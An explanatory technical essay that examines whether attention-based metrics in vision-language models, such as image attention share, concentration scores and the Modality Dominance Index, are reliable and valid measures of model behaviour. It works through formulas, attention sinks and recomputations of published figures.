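# Are attention-based metrics reliable measures of how multimodal models behave?

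## What attention metrics measure, and what reliability means

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and writes text in reply. Units inside it called attention heads compute weights between 0 and 1 for how much of each earlier piece of the input flows into the piece the model is processing. Many researchers with access to a model's internals condense these weights into a single number, an attention metric, such as the share of attention that goes to the image, and treat it as a summary of how the model uses the image. Companies that offer a model only as an online service do not expose its weights, so the published evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

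In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) plotted two attention metrics on five datasets: the total attention weight on the image and a score for how concentrated the attention is. They called these metrics "reliable indicators of consistent model behavior across diverse datasets". This combines two claims, that the metrics are similar across datasets and that they indicate how the model behaves. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

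### From pixels to attention weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. To process a picture, a separate network called a vision encoder first cuts it into small square patches and computes a vector for each. In Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, another small network then compresses every 2 × 2 block of these vectors into one visual token, whose vector is the same length as a text token's (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The visual and text tokens form a single sequence, and the language model runs the same computation on both. Qwen3-VL also adds further image features directly to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model, and the attention weights do not capture this addition.

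The number of visual tokens per picture depends on the model. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that is still a standard test subject, turns every picture into 576 tokens. Under the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts as images, an 896 × 896 pixel picture becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, because the newer model uses patches 16 pixels wide instead of 14. Since Qwen2-VL, the count in this family has also varied with picture size (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026). A metric that sums attention over the image therefore sums a different number of terms from one model to the next, and often from one picture to the next.

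The language model itself is a stack of layers, and each layer holds many heads side by side. When a head updates a token, it computes a query vector from that token and a key vector from every token it can draw on, meaning the token itself and all earlier ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced this design, sets the score of each pair as the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function turns the scores *s* into attention weights *a*:

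$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value vector (its content, as this head encodes it) by the token's weight and sums the results.

For example, an attention head might update the last of five tokens: a start marker (which many models place before the input), one image token that shows sky, another that shows a kite, and the words "kite" and "colour".

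| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 2 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| image: sky | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| image: kite | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| "kite" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| "colour" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The image attention share, the sum of the weights on image tokens, is 0.25. If the start marker's score rises from 2 to 3 and the two image tokens' scores and all others stay the same, the image share drops to about 0.14. This happens because the weights must add up to 1, so a larger weight on the start marker reduces all the others. Start markers are often attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention while contributing little content. If this marker's value vector is close to zero, half of the head's attention adds almost nothing to the result, and the drop in image share reflects a change in how much attention goes to a token that contributes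 almost nothing.

### From thousands of weights to one number

The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Bi and colleagues ran it on PointQA, a set of counting questions with one-digit answers, where the input averages about 650 tokens. That gives about 666,000 attention weights for a single digit of output. Reducing these weights to one number requires a series of choices, most of which have no obviously right answer.

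Some researchers average attention over heads, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do within each layer in *Seeing but Not Believing*. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) computes the image share and the entropy (the spread of attention over the image) head by head, on the ground that heads in the same layer can serve quite different functions. Averaging can hide such differences. If two heads in a layer put 0.80 of their attention on the image and the other thirty put 0.05 there, the layer average is about 0.10, which matches neither group.

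Results also depend on which layers are measured. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, report their metric separately for the first two, middle two and last two layers. For one model on one benchmark, it rises from 2.26 in the first two layers to 33.10 in the last two. In some newer models, most layers have no attention weights to measure. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every ordinary attention layer, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). A linear-attention layer compresses everything it has processed into a fixed-size state and has no weight for each token (*TokenGate*, 2026). Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, could examine only 128 heads in eight layers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, because metrics based on attention weights can't be applied to the other three quarters of its layers.

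The choice that papers tend to pass over most quickly is the attention source: the token positions whose outgoing attention the researcher reads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, make it explicit in the formula for scoring a head:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \in T} a_{ij}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}} \frac{\sum_{i \in Q} r_i}{|Q|}$$

Here *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and *T* is the set of image tokens in the region of interest, so *r*<sub>i</sub> is the attention that token *i* sends to that region. *Q* is the set of tokens used as the attention source, and |*Q*| is the number of tokens in it. The score *M* averages *r* over those tokens and then over the *n* examples. The study tested three choices of *Q*: the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, and the words of the generated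 answer. It ranked the heads of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and compared the top 100 under each setting. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of these heads. A median of 84 heads stayed in the top 100 when photographs replaced comic strips, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when the attention source changed. So a ranking can look stable across datasets partly because changing the dataset affects it less than changing the question type or the attention source.

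Wang and colleagues show how the choice of source token can hide a difference in attention. Their model writes out its reasoning before it answers. At the tokens where the reasoning states a visual fact, a few selected heads attend more to the relevant region than to a background area of equal size, with a score of about 0.75, where 0.50 means no preference. At the final answer token, the score is 0.50. A researcher who read only the answer token would conclude that these heads do not distinguish the evidence from its surroundings. Studies of hallucination also differ in the source they use. *Visual Attention Drifts,but Anchors Hold* (2026) reads attention from the text tokens, while *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) averages over all positions, so their methods would give different numbers for the same head on the same picture.

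Metrics also differ in how they normalise attention. In the five-token example, the image share is 0.25. Wang and colleagues divide by the total attention on the image, which gives the kite patch 0.73, and that figure doesn't change when the start marker's score goes up. Wu and colleagues' Modality Dominance Index (MDI) divides the average attention per text token by the average per non-text token, which gives 2 here if the start marker counts as text. The same five weights could correctly be described as a quarter of attention on the image, a strong preference for the kite, or text dominance by two to one.

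Finally, most studies average over samples. Bi and colleagues averaged over 5,700. A head with an image share of 0.25 on every question has the same mean as a head with a share of 0.05 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half. This may not matter much when comparing whole models, but it matters a good deal when deciding which particular answer to distrust.

### Four behaviours that are easy to run together

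Researchers treat attention metrics as measures of at least four things. The first is image reliance, or how much the model's output depends on the image, which researchers can test by changing or removing the image and comparing the outputs. The second is whether the model's attention falls on the part of the image that the question is about. Checking this requires images with the relevant region marked. The third is correctness, or agreement with a reference answer. The fourth is hallucination, or stating things that the image does not show.

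These are distinct, as ordinary cases show. A model asked the colour of a banana can correctly answer "yellow" without using an image at all. A model that misreads a blurred road sign relies on the image and may attend to the right spot, but its answer is still wrong. A caption can name the main object correctly and also mention a dog that isn't in the scene.

Liu and colleagues found that deeper layers put more attention on the marked evidence than on the rest of the image whether or not the answer was right. A metric built on those layers could therefore be a decent measure of whether a model looks at the right region but a poor measure of whether it answers correctly. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found almost no correlation between the sharpness of attention and correctness, even though hiding the most-attended patches lowered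 accuracy. Wang and colleagues, however, report that models put more attention on the evidence when they answer correctly. The two results are compatible because attention can be sharply focused on the wrong place, and Wang and colleagues used annotations to identify the right place.

Attention maps can be unreliable even for location. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested whether they match the point a model gives when asked to locate something. The maps did no better than chance, even at the best of 36 layers, because most of the attention went to sink tokens. The heads that Wang and colleagues selected do find the evidence, so a map's reliability depends heavily on which heads it includes.

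Attention weights are limited in principle as a measure of image reliance, because they show only what happened with the given image, and reliance depends on what would happen with a different one. Kadir and Sonntag therefore treat where a head attends as correlational evidence and require an intervention before they say that a model uses the head. Wu and colleagues similarly describe their own index as a diagnostic statistic of allocation, not a causal measure of importance.

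### Reliability, validity and four kinds of consistency

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result when the only changes are ones that should not affect it. Validity is the degree to which a measurement tracks the property its users claim it measures. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people work with AI, takes both terms from the social sciences and points out that a measure can be reliable without being valid.

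A change of dataset is not always a change "that should not matter." If one dataset asks about bananas and another asks how many people are in a crowd, models rely on the image to different degrees, so a valid measure of image reliance should give different values for the two. Stability alone is not enough, since a metric that returned 0.25 for every input would be perfectly stable. *Offloading Score* (2026), which develops a metric for people's reliance on AI tools, checks both that the metric stays stable when something irrelevant changes and that it responds when something relevant does.

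"Consistent across datasets" can also mean different things. It can mean that the values are equal, as when a model's image share is 0.25 on two datasets. Or it can mean that the models rank in the same order. If three models score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 on one dataset and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on another, every value halves but the ranking stays the same.

Reliability can mean that the pattern over layers and heads stays the same, so that the heads with the highest scores on one dataset also have the highest on the next, whatever the overall level. Bi and colleagues base their claim mainly on this kind of consistency. Wang and colleagues ranked heads on two datasets and found a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be the identical order. Such a figure is more impressive when the datasets are very different. *Head Pursuit* (2025) selected the most relevant heads of a LLaVA model for each of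 several datasets and found that datasets with related content shared more of them.

Finally, reliability can mean that a metric relates to behaviour in the same way across datasets. For example, on every dataset, answers with a higher share of attention on the image might change more when the researcher removes the image.

Only this last kind bears directly on validity. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads 5 kg too high. A woman who weighs 70 kg sees 75 every morning, in whatever room she puts it, so the values are equal. The members of her household, who weigh 60, 70 and 80 kg, see 65, 75 and 85, in the same order each time. If the scale has a sensor under each corner, the way her weight divides among the corners repeats too. To find the 5 kg error, she has to put a known weight on the scale. Repeating her readings can expose random error, which varies from one reading to the next, but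 not systematic error, which stays the same. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, draws the same distinction from measurement theory.

If anything, the comparison is too favorable to attention metrics. The faulty scale still responds to weight and ranks the household correctly, whereas an attention metric may respond mostly to something else, such as the number of image tokens or attention sinks. Using such a metric is then more like using an accurate scale to measure fitness.

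Just as a scale is checked against a known weight, an attention metric can be checked against an independent measure of the behaviour, such as the drop in accuracy when the image is missing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which covers the evaluation of AI agents, calls this kind of check by its standard name, criterion validity, meaning that the score has to correlate with an external criterion. The correlation also has to be strong enough to use, because a correlation of zero on every dataset would be consistent but useless.

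## What the formulas determine before any model is tested

Some changes in an attention metric follow from the arithmetic of its formula alone. Adding image tokens, or averaging the heads before dividing instead of after, can change the result a good deal even if every head treats each token as it did before.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

Wu and colleagues read the attention for their Modality Dominance Index (MDI), the average per text token divided by the average per non-text token, at the tokens that the model generates. They write *A*<sub>T</sub> for the total attention on text tokens and *A*<sub>O</sub> for the total on all others, scaled so that the two add up to 1, and |*T*| and |*O*| for the numbers of tokens:

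$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|} = \frac{A_T}{A_O}\cdot\frac{|O|}{|T|}$$

They call values above 1 text dominance and treat values close to 1 as balanced influence.

The right-hand form is only a rearrangement, but it makes the problem easy to see. One factor is how attention divides between text and image. The other is how many image tokens there are per text token, which depends on the size of the picture and how the model cuts it up. Suppose a model always gives half of its attention to a text of 100 tokens and half to the image (own calculation):

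| Image tokens | Attention on the image | MDI | AEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.50 | 2.56 | 1.78 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 10.24 | 5.62 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 40.96 | 20.98 |

Quadrupling the picture's width and height makes "text dominance" sixteen times as strong, while half of the attention still goes to the image. A per-token figure is useful for judging whether a model wastes computation on image tokens, because it shows how little attention each one gets. But image reliance concerns the image as a whole, and a reader doesn't rely less on a photograph because it has more pixels.

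The last column is Wu and colleagues' second metric, the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI). It divides the text's share of attention by the text's share of tokens, *q*. If the MDI is *m*, each text token gets *m* times the attention of a non-text token, so the text's share of attention is *qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*). Dividing by *q* gives

$$\text{AEI} = \frac{m}{1 + q(m-1)}$$

When *m* is above 1, the denominator is also above 1, so the AEI must be smaller than the MDI. For a fixed *q*, the two rise and fall together. The AEI can be calculated from the MDI and the token counts, so it adds no further information about the model, although Wu and colleagues present the pair as a way to separate dominance from efficiency.

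### Checking the published figures

Wu and colleagues ran five image models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that leaves out questions answerable from the text alone. They report these MDI values:

| Model | First two layers | Middle two layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.84 | 54.96 | 26.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.33 | 92.21 | 24.46 |
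| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.58 | 10.23 | 17.37 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.27 | 3.78 | 28.39 |

They conclude that models still rely mainly on text when most of the input is not text. Yet according to their appendix, image tokens get 54.4% of the attention in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the MDI is 33.10. The average text token there gets far more attention than the average image token, but the image tokens together get more attention than the text tokens. The MDI reflects only the per-token difference.

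Comparisons between models are affected more. The MDI rises with the size of the Qwen model in the middle layers but falls with size in the last layers, so whether larger models appear more or less text-dominated depends on the layers chosen. Wu and colleagues also compare the late-layer values of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B and suggest that Qwen's more integrated design amplifies text dominance. But LLaVA gives the image only 28.4% of its late-layer attention, about half of what Qwen gives it, so LLaVA is more text-dominated by that measure. Qwen has the higher MDI because it spreads its larger share over many more image tokens.

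Estimates of the image share also vary. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports that attention from text to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 drops from 68% in the first layer to about 4% after layer 18. Wu and colleagues measure attention at generated tokens instead, which may explain part of the gap between 4% and 28%.

Some of the printed values also conflict with the algebra. For the early layers of Kimi-VL, the table gives an MDI of 2.27 and an AEI of 3.91, although the AEI should be smaller. The order of averaging may explain this. Wu and colleagues first average over heads and layers. They then compute the MDI from per-token scores averaged over samples, but the AEI from average attention totals and average token counts. If inputs differ in length, the two calculations do not use exactly the same totals, and the AEI can come out above the MDI. This accounts for a small violation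 in the early layers of an audio model (MDI 1.02, AEI 1.32).

It does not explain Kimi-VL's values. The totals in the appendix reproduce the AEI of 3.91, but they give an MDI of 8.5 when averaged per token and 11.2 when taken directly (own calculation). For the last layers, they give 2.8 where the table has 28.39, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Kimi-VL's text dominance falls with depth in the recomputed values but rises more than tenfold in the printed ones.

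The AEI reported for Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues report that it falls from 14.24 in the early layers to 1.42 in the late ones while the MDI rises, and they interpret this as a trade-off between textual control and efficiency. But the two indices can't move in opposite directions like this for the same inputs. The late-layer totals give an AEI of about 14.2 (own calculation), so the early and late values were probably swapped. If so, the AEI rises with the MDI and there is no trade-off.

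The same totals give a late-layer MDI of 25.3, compared with the printed 33.10. Both values use an average of exactly 3,584 non-text tokens. The appendix gives this average for both images and videos, but its stated pixel limit would allow only about 1,280 tokens per image. With 1,280 tokens and the same division of attention, the MDI would be about 9 (own calculation). Most of these discrepancies may be clerical errors, and either way an average text token gets more attention than an average image token in all of these models. But how much more is uncertain, and the claim of text dominance gets its force from the size of that difference.

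### Copying tokens and averaging heads

To test whether the number of tokens drives text dominance, Wu and colleagues kept the text fixed and repeated the non-text tokens five and ten times. In Qwen2-Audio, which answered questions about recorded conversations, the late-layer MDI rose from 1.16 to 6.73 with five repetitions and 8.70 with ten. In ChatTS, a time-series model, it rose from 3.52 to 9.28 and 16.25. In GraphGPT, a model for graph data, it rose from 0.20 to 1.35; at 0.20, graph tokens get more attention than text tokens. They conclude that extra tokens dilute attention, and that text dominance results from the structure of the input rather than a fixed bias in the model.

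If the copies merely divided the attention that the original recording had, the audio model's MDI would rise in proportion, from 1.16 to 5.80 and 11.60 (own calculation). If each copy had the same score as its original, the MDI of a single head would not change, because the softmax would divide every weight by the same larger sum. The ratio of text to audio attention per token would stay at 1.16. The measured values at ten copies lie between these two cases for all three models, which might suggest that heads partly shift their attention towards text.

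But the MDI can rise even if no head shifts its attention, because Wu and colleagues average over heads before they take the ratio. For example, suppose an invented layer has two heads and the input has 100 text tokens and 100 non-text tokens. In head A, every token has an unnormalised weight of 1 (the weight before the softmax divides by the sum). In head B, text tokens also have a weight of 1, but non-text tokens have 0.01. The ratio of text to non-text weight is therefore 1 in head A and 100 in head B.

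| | Non-text share, head A | Non-text share, head B | Non-text share, average | MDI of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 non-text tokens | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 non-text tokens | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 10.0 |

After tenfold copying, head A still gives a text token exactly as much attention as a non-text token, and head B still gives a text token a hundred times as much. But the MDI of the averaged attention more than triples, because it is a mean of the two ratios, weighted by the attention each head gives an average non-text token. Copying cuts that attention sharply in head A and hardly at all in head B, so head B's weight in the mean grows from 2% to 9%.

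Fivefold copying gives 6.4 in this example, so the full series is 2.9, 6.4 and 10.0. The middle layers of Qwen2-Audio gave 3.24, 8.09 and 10.10. The example shows that a rise of the published size can occur without any change in how any head treats the two kinds of token. Its weights are invented, so the resemblance is not evidence that Qwen2-Audio has heads like these.

The image attention share has the same weakness, but in the opposite direction. In the example, the non-text share of the averaged attention doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. One researcher could report from these weights that the layer's attention had shifted towards the non-text input, while another could report that text dominance had tripled.

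Computing the ratio within each head and then averaging would avoid the artefact, because the mean of the two ratios is 50.5 both before and after copying. Unlike in the example, copies in a real model sit at different positions, which can change their scores, and changes in early layers alter the vectors that later layers receive. Wu and colleagues list possible confounds in token replication among their limitations.

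To reduce text dominance, they propose removing image tokens. They removed 90% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping those that the vision encoder's own attention marked as important. The late-layer MDI dropped from 17.37 to 1.84, which they take as a sign that the model makes better use of the image. If the remaining image tokens had received the same total attention as the full set, the MDI would have fallen tenfold, to 1.74 (own calculation). The change in token count alone would therefore produce nearly the whole improvement.

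Their comparison of selection methods points the same way. When three methods each removed 90% of the image tokens, the MDI was almost identical, between 3.46 and 3.51, but accuracy ranged from 30.29% to 33.70%. They also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about videos:

| Video tokens kept | MDI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all | 523.83 | 61% |
| the half with the most attention | 271.68 | 64% |
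| a random half | 313.70 | 58% |

Keeping a random half reduced the MDI by 40% but also lowered accuracy by three points. An MDI closer to 1 evidently doesn't guarantee that a model uses its input better.

### Comparing only inputs with similar token counts

*Diagnosing the Curse* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls the token-count problem the scaling paradox and proposes a metric to avoid it, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance (DSMD). DSMD conditions on quantiles of the token count, so that the attention analysis compares inputs of similar length. A picture with 4,000 tokens is then no longer "more text-dominated" than one with 250 merely because it is larger. DSMD also replaces plain aggregation over layers with aggregation weighted by accuracy, which is intended to pick out the layers that drive correct predictions.

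He and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-VL with pictures from 112 × 112 to 896 × 896 pixels. These sizes give 16 to 1,024 image tokens in this model, so the MDI would rise 64-fold if the division of attention stayed fixed (own calculation). They report that the standard metrics drifted towards extreme text dominance as resolution increased, while DSMD levelled off around the point where extra resolution stopped helping the model.

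Conditioning on token count is a sensible fix for comparisons within one model. It helps less between models, because LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into 576 tokens and so can't be compared with Qwen at any other count. Weighting by accuracy makes the metric harder to validate, because a later correlation with accuracy would partly reflect how the metric was built. A validity check would need some other outcome, such as the effect of removing the image.

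### A concentration score that depends on the image share

Bi and colleagues pair the image attention share with a concentration score, which is supposed to be high when a head focuses on a small part of the image. They start from the entropy *H* of the attention weights, a quantity that is low when a few tokens hold most of the weight and high when the weight spreads evenly. They then compare it with the largest value it could have:

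$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log(a_j + \epsilon), \qquad C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2(N + \epsilon)}$$

Here *a*<sub>j</sub> is the weight on token *j*, *N* is the number of tokens, and *ε* is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Bi and colleagues state that *C* ranges from 0 to 1.

The score works as intended if the weights add up to 1. The weights on the image tokens alone usually don't, because the head also attends to text, and the printed formula has no step that rescales them. Suppose a head puts a total of *s* on 576 image tokens and spreads it perfectly evenly. It has no focus at all, so *C* should be 0. Leaving out the negligible *ε* and using base-2 logarithms throughout, the formula gives

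$$C = 1 - s + \frac{s \log_2 s}{\log_2 576}$$

A head that spreads its image attention evenly has a "concentration" of 0.86 if its image share is 0.1, and 0.17 if its share is 0.8 (own calculation). For such heads, the score is roughly one minus the image share. A head that puts 0.8 of its attention on ten of the 576 image tokens scores 0.68, so the formula ranks it as less concentrated than a head that spreads 0.1 over the entire image.

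If Bi and colleagues computed the score this way, their two metrics partly measure the same thing. Heads with a low image share would tend to score high on concentration in any model and on any dataset, so some of the similarity between the scatter plots would come from the formula.

They may instead have summed over all roughly 650 input tokens, whose weights do add up to 1, but then the score would not be specific to the image. A head that puts 0.9 on the start marker and spreads the rest evenly over the image would score 0.85 (own calculation). Dividing each image token's weight by the image share first would solve both problems.

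A smaller problem is that the logarithm in the denominator has base 2, while the one in the numerator has no stated base. If the numerator uses the natural logarithm, as most software does by default, a perfectly even head with all of its attention on the image scores 0.31, and the range is no longer 0 to 1. This squeezes all scores towards 1 but doesn't change their order when *N* is the same, so it matters mainly when comparing values between papers.

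Bi and colleagues also use *C* to rank heads. They multiply a head's attention on the image by 1 + *C* · *f*(*l*), where *l* is the layer number and *f* decreases with depth, to offset the lower concentration in early layers. One term of *f* is *k* / (*l* + *ε*). They number layers from 0, so this term is *k* / *ε* in the first layer, which is very large unless *ε* is fairly large compared with *k*. This kind of ranking favours early heads before any model is tested.

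### Attention sinks

A head must distribute all of its attention even when no token holds anything useful for the current step, and much of it often goes to a sink such as the start marker. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that the strongest text sink, a single token, received between 40% and 65% of the question's attention in seven vision-language models whose layers can all attend to the whole input.

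This strongly affects the MDI, which has to assign that token to a modality. Suppose the text sink gets 0.57 of the attention, as in Qwen3-VL-8B, 99 other text tokens share 0.13, and 1,000 image tokens share 0.30. All of these figures except the 0.57 are invented. The MDI is 23.3 if the sink counts as text and 4.4 if it is left out, so more than four fifths of the apparent text dominance would come from one token, which is often the same in every prompt.

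Images can also have sinks. Zhang and colleagues define a visual sink as an image token that gets at least 100 times its even share of the image's attention and lies outside the object that the question is about. Seven of the ten models they studied had strong visual sinks. In four of these models, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Such a token would raise a concentration score even if the weights were properly rescaled. If one background patch holds 0.76 of the attention on 576 image tokens and the other patches share the rest evenly, the score is 0.67 (own calculation), even though that patch is irrelevant to the question.

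Zhang and colleagues also found that an image token becomes a sink when its key vector points in the same direction as the text sink's key, so that the same queries match both. When they gave this key to eight random image tokens, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they drew at most 9%.

They then removed the alignment from the sinks without changing the queries or value vectors. In the four models, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21, while attention on the relevant object did not change. Accuracy moved by at most three percentage points. The image attention share can therefore fall by ten or twenty points with little effect on accuracy. The edit also improved the attention map. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token lay on the relevant object in 47% of the pictures, up from none.

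Sinks also affect comparisons between models. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models, and visual sinks receive 2% of the attention within the image in the first model and 24% in the second. A difference in concentration between the two could easily come from their sinks.

Filtering out sinks is hard because researchers disagree about how to find them. One method, from Kang and colleagues, looks for tokens whose hidden state (the model's running vector for a token) has extreme values in the same few dimensions as the start marker's. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) uses this method and finds that the language model largely disregards the vision encoder's sinks, and that its own sinks are different tokens. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that the longer an image token's vector is in the encoder, the more attention the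 language model gives it. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because attention can generally rise with vector length even if the few tokens that get the most attention are not the ones with the longest vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that the overall length of a token's hidden state identified sinks in some model families but did worse than chance in at least one model, while the direction of the token's key identified them in all seven they tested.

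Some attention sinks contribute substantially to a layer's output. Most layers of Gemma-4 attend only within a sliding window of recent tokens, so the question's tokens often cannot attend to the start of the prompt. When that happens, some image tokens serve as sinks instead. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, so it would be a mistake to discard them as noise.

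### Weighting attention by the size of the values

A metric can account for sinks by including the size of the value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose measuring the length of each term in a head's output, ‖*a*<sub>ij</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>)‖, instead of the weight *a*<sub>ij</sub> alone. The vector *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is token *j* after the head's value and output transformations.

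They tested this on BERT, an early text-only model, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, received remarkably large weights that had puzzled earlier researchers. But its weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled and the token contributed little. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. In a translation model, the weighted lengths also matched German words with their English counterparts more accurately than the raw weights did.

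In the five-token example from the previous section, suppose that the start marker's transformed vector has a length of 0.1 and all others have a length of 1. Raising the start marker's score from 2 to 3 then cuts the image's share of raw attention from 0.25 to 0.14, but its share of the weighted lengths only from 0.45 to 0.39 (own calculation). The weighted share is therefore much less sensitive to changes in the sink. However, it does not reflect that everything this head adds to the model, including the image's part, has become smaller.

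Lengths also ignore direction. If two tokens have equal weights of 0.5 and values of +3 and −1 along the same line, their terms are +1.5 and −0.5 and the output is 1. By length, the second token contributes a quarter. In fact, it pulls the output the other way. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, address this by projecting each term onto the output *o*<sub>i</sub>:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

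Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is the transformed value vector, Kobayashi and colleagues' *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>). The contributions add up to 1 and can be negative, as in the example, where they are 1.5 and −0.5. Cunningham and Cirone also have a version that projects onto the combined output of all heads in a layer, so a head that adds little to that output gets little weight.

They compared the measures on four language models by setting the values of the tokens each measure ranked as most important to zero and recording how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention was the worst guide to which tokens mattered, attention weighted by vector length was better, and contribution weights were the best. They left sinks in place in the main comparison because removing them does outsized damage. They also argue that sinks actively suppress other tokens' contributions by pointing in the opposite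 direction, contrary to the usual view that sinks are passive. None of the four models processes images, so the ranking may not carry over exactly to vision-language models, though the algebra does.

In vision-language models, how closely attention weights match the model's use of the image depends on the layer. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) blocked the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, stayed at 62.0%. Redirecting all of the image attention in those layers to one randomly chosen image token also caused no loss. In layers 9 to 15, blocking the most-attended 10% lowered accuracy from 61.95% to 54.09%, while blocking the least-attended 10% did almost nothing. Weights in the middle layers therefore partly indicate which image tokens matter, but the first two layers,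 which supply the "early" column of the MDI table, put high attention on the image and make little use of its content.

Even with better weighting within a layer, the MDI counts all attention on the question's words as attention to text. By the late layers, the vectors of those words have already absorbed information from the image, so attention on them can carry visual content. Fan and colleagues removed the image tokens from layers 26 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B while it generated its answers, and its score on MM-Vet, a benchmark with open-ended questions, went from 31.2 to 31.1. Removing them from all 32 layers lowered the score to 26.1. A high MDI at the end of the network is therefore compatible with a model that extracted the relevant information from the image ten layers earlier.

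## Measurements repeated across datasets and model variants

The simplest test of an attention metric's reliability is to compute it again on other data. Bi and colleagues did this with nine LLaVA-type models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, built on language models from four families (Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3 and Vicuna). On their project page, they call the behaviour of visual heads, the heads that send much attention to the image, a quantifiable metric of a model's capabilities. On a poster, they suggest that it could reduce the need for extensive benchmark testing.

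### A metric that changed with the dataset

Bi and colleagues began with the 5,700 counting questions from PointQA and measured attention from the answer token. Some questions name the object ("How many people are in the picture?"), some use a broader word ("How many beings are there?"), and some use only a pronoun ("How many of these are there?"). They asked each type with and without a box drawn on the image, giving six conditions.

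Naming the object led some otherwise inactive heads, such as head 12 in layer 30, to put more weight on the image. Adding the box changed attention very little, apart from somewhat higher image attention for questions that point to the object without naming it. The small effect is odd because the box matters most when the wording doesn't identify what to count. Attention also didn't become more focused on the region inside the box. Either the models made little use of the box or the metric missed their use of it. Comparing accuracy with and without the box would help distinguish these explanations.

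They then added four benchmarks: MMBench and SEED, which have multiple-choice questions on many topics; POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present; and QBench, which covers low-level properties such as blur. Raw attention weights had similar patterns across models on PointQA's pointing questions but not on MMBench and POPE, where they differed mainly in the first few layers.

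To find out why, Bi and colleagues used the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate vectors into word predictions at every layer. The final answer became the top prediction within the first few layers on the four added benchmarks, but only near the last layer on the PointQA questions. In the supplement, Bi and colleagues suggest that the model stops attending to the image once it has confirmed its answer.

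This explanation fits the data only loosely. An early answer should change attention in the later layers, but the differences were mainly in the first few layers. Fan and colleagues' results for the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B also cast doubt on the idea that models generally settle on an answer so early.

To address this, Bi and colleagues added the concentration score. For each model and dataset, they plotted every head's image attention against its concentration. They judged each model's plots consistent across the five datasets, most clearly for the 13-billion-parameter models.

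Trying a second metric after the first has failed is ordinary exploratory research, but the five datasets that prompted the change can't independently test the new metric. If the new plots had also differed, the researchers could have kept trying metrics until one looked stable. A fair test would apply the chosen metric, unchanged, to datasets that weren't used to choose it.

It is also unclear how much the concentration score contributed. Bi and colleagues report that the layer-by-layer pattern with concentration looks similar to the one with attention weight alone. If so, it is hard to see how concentration removed the inconsistency. The second axis may also partly repeat the first, because the score depends on the image share in the printed formula.

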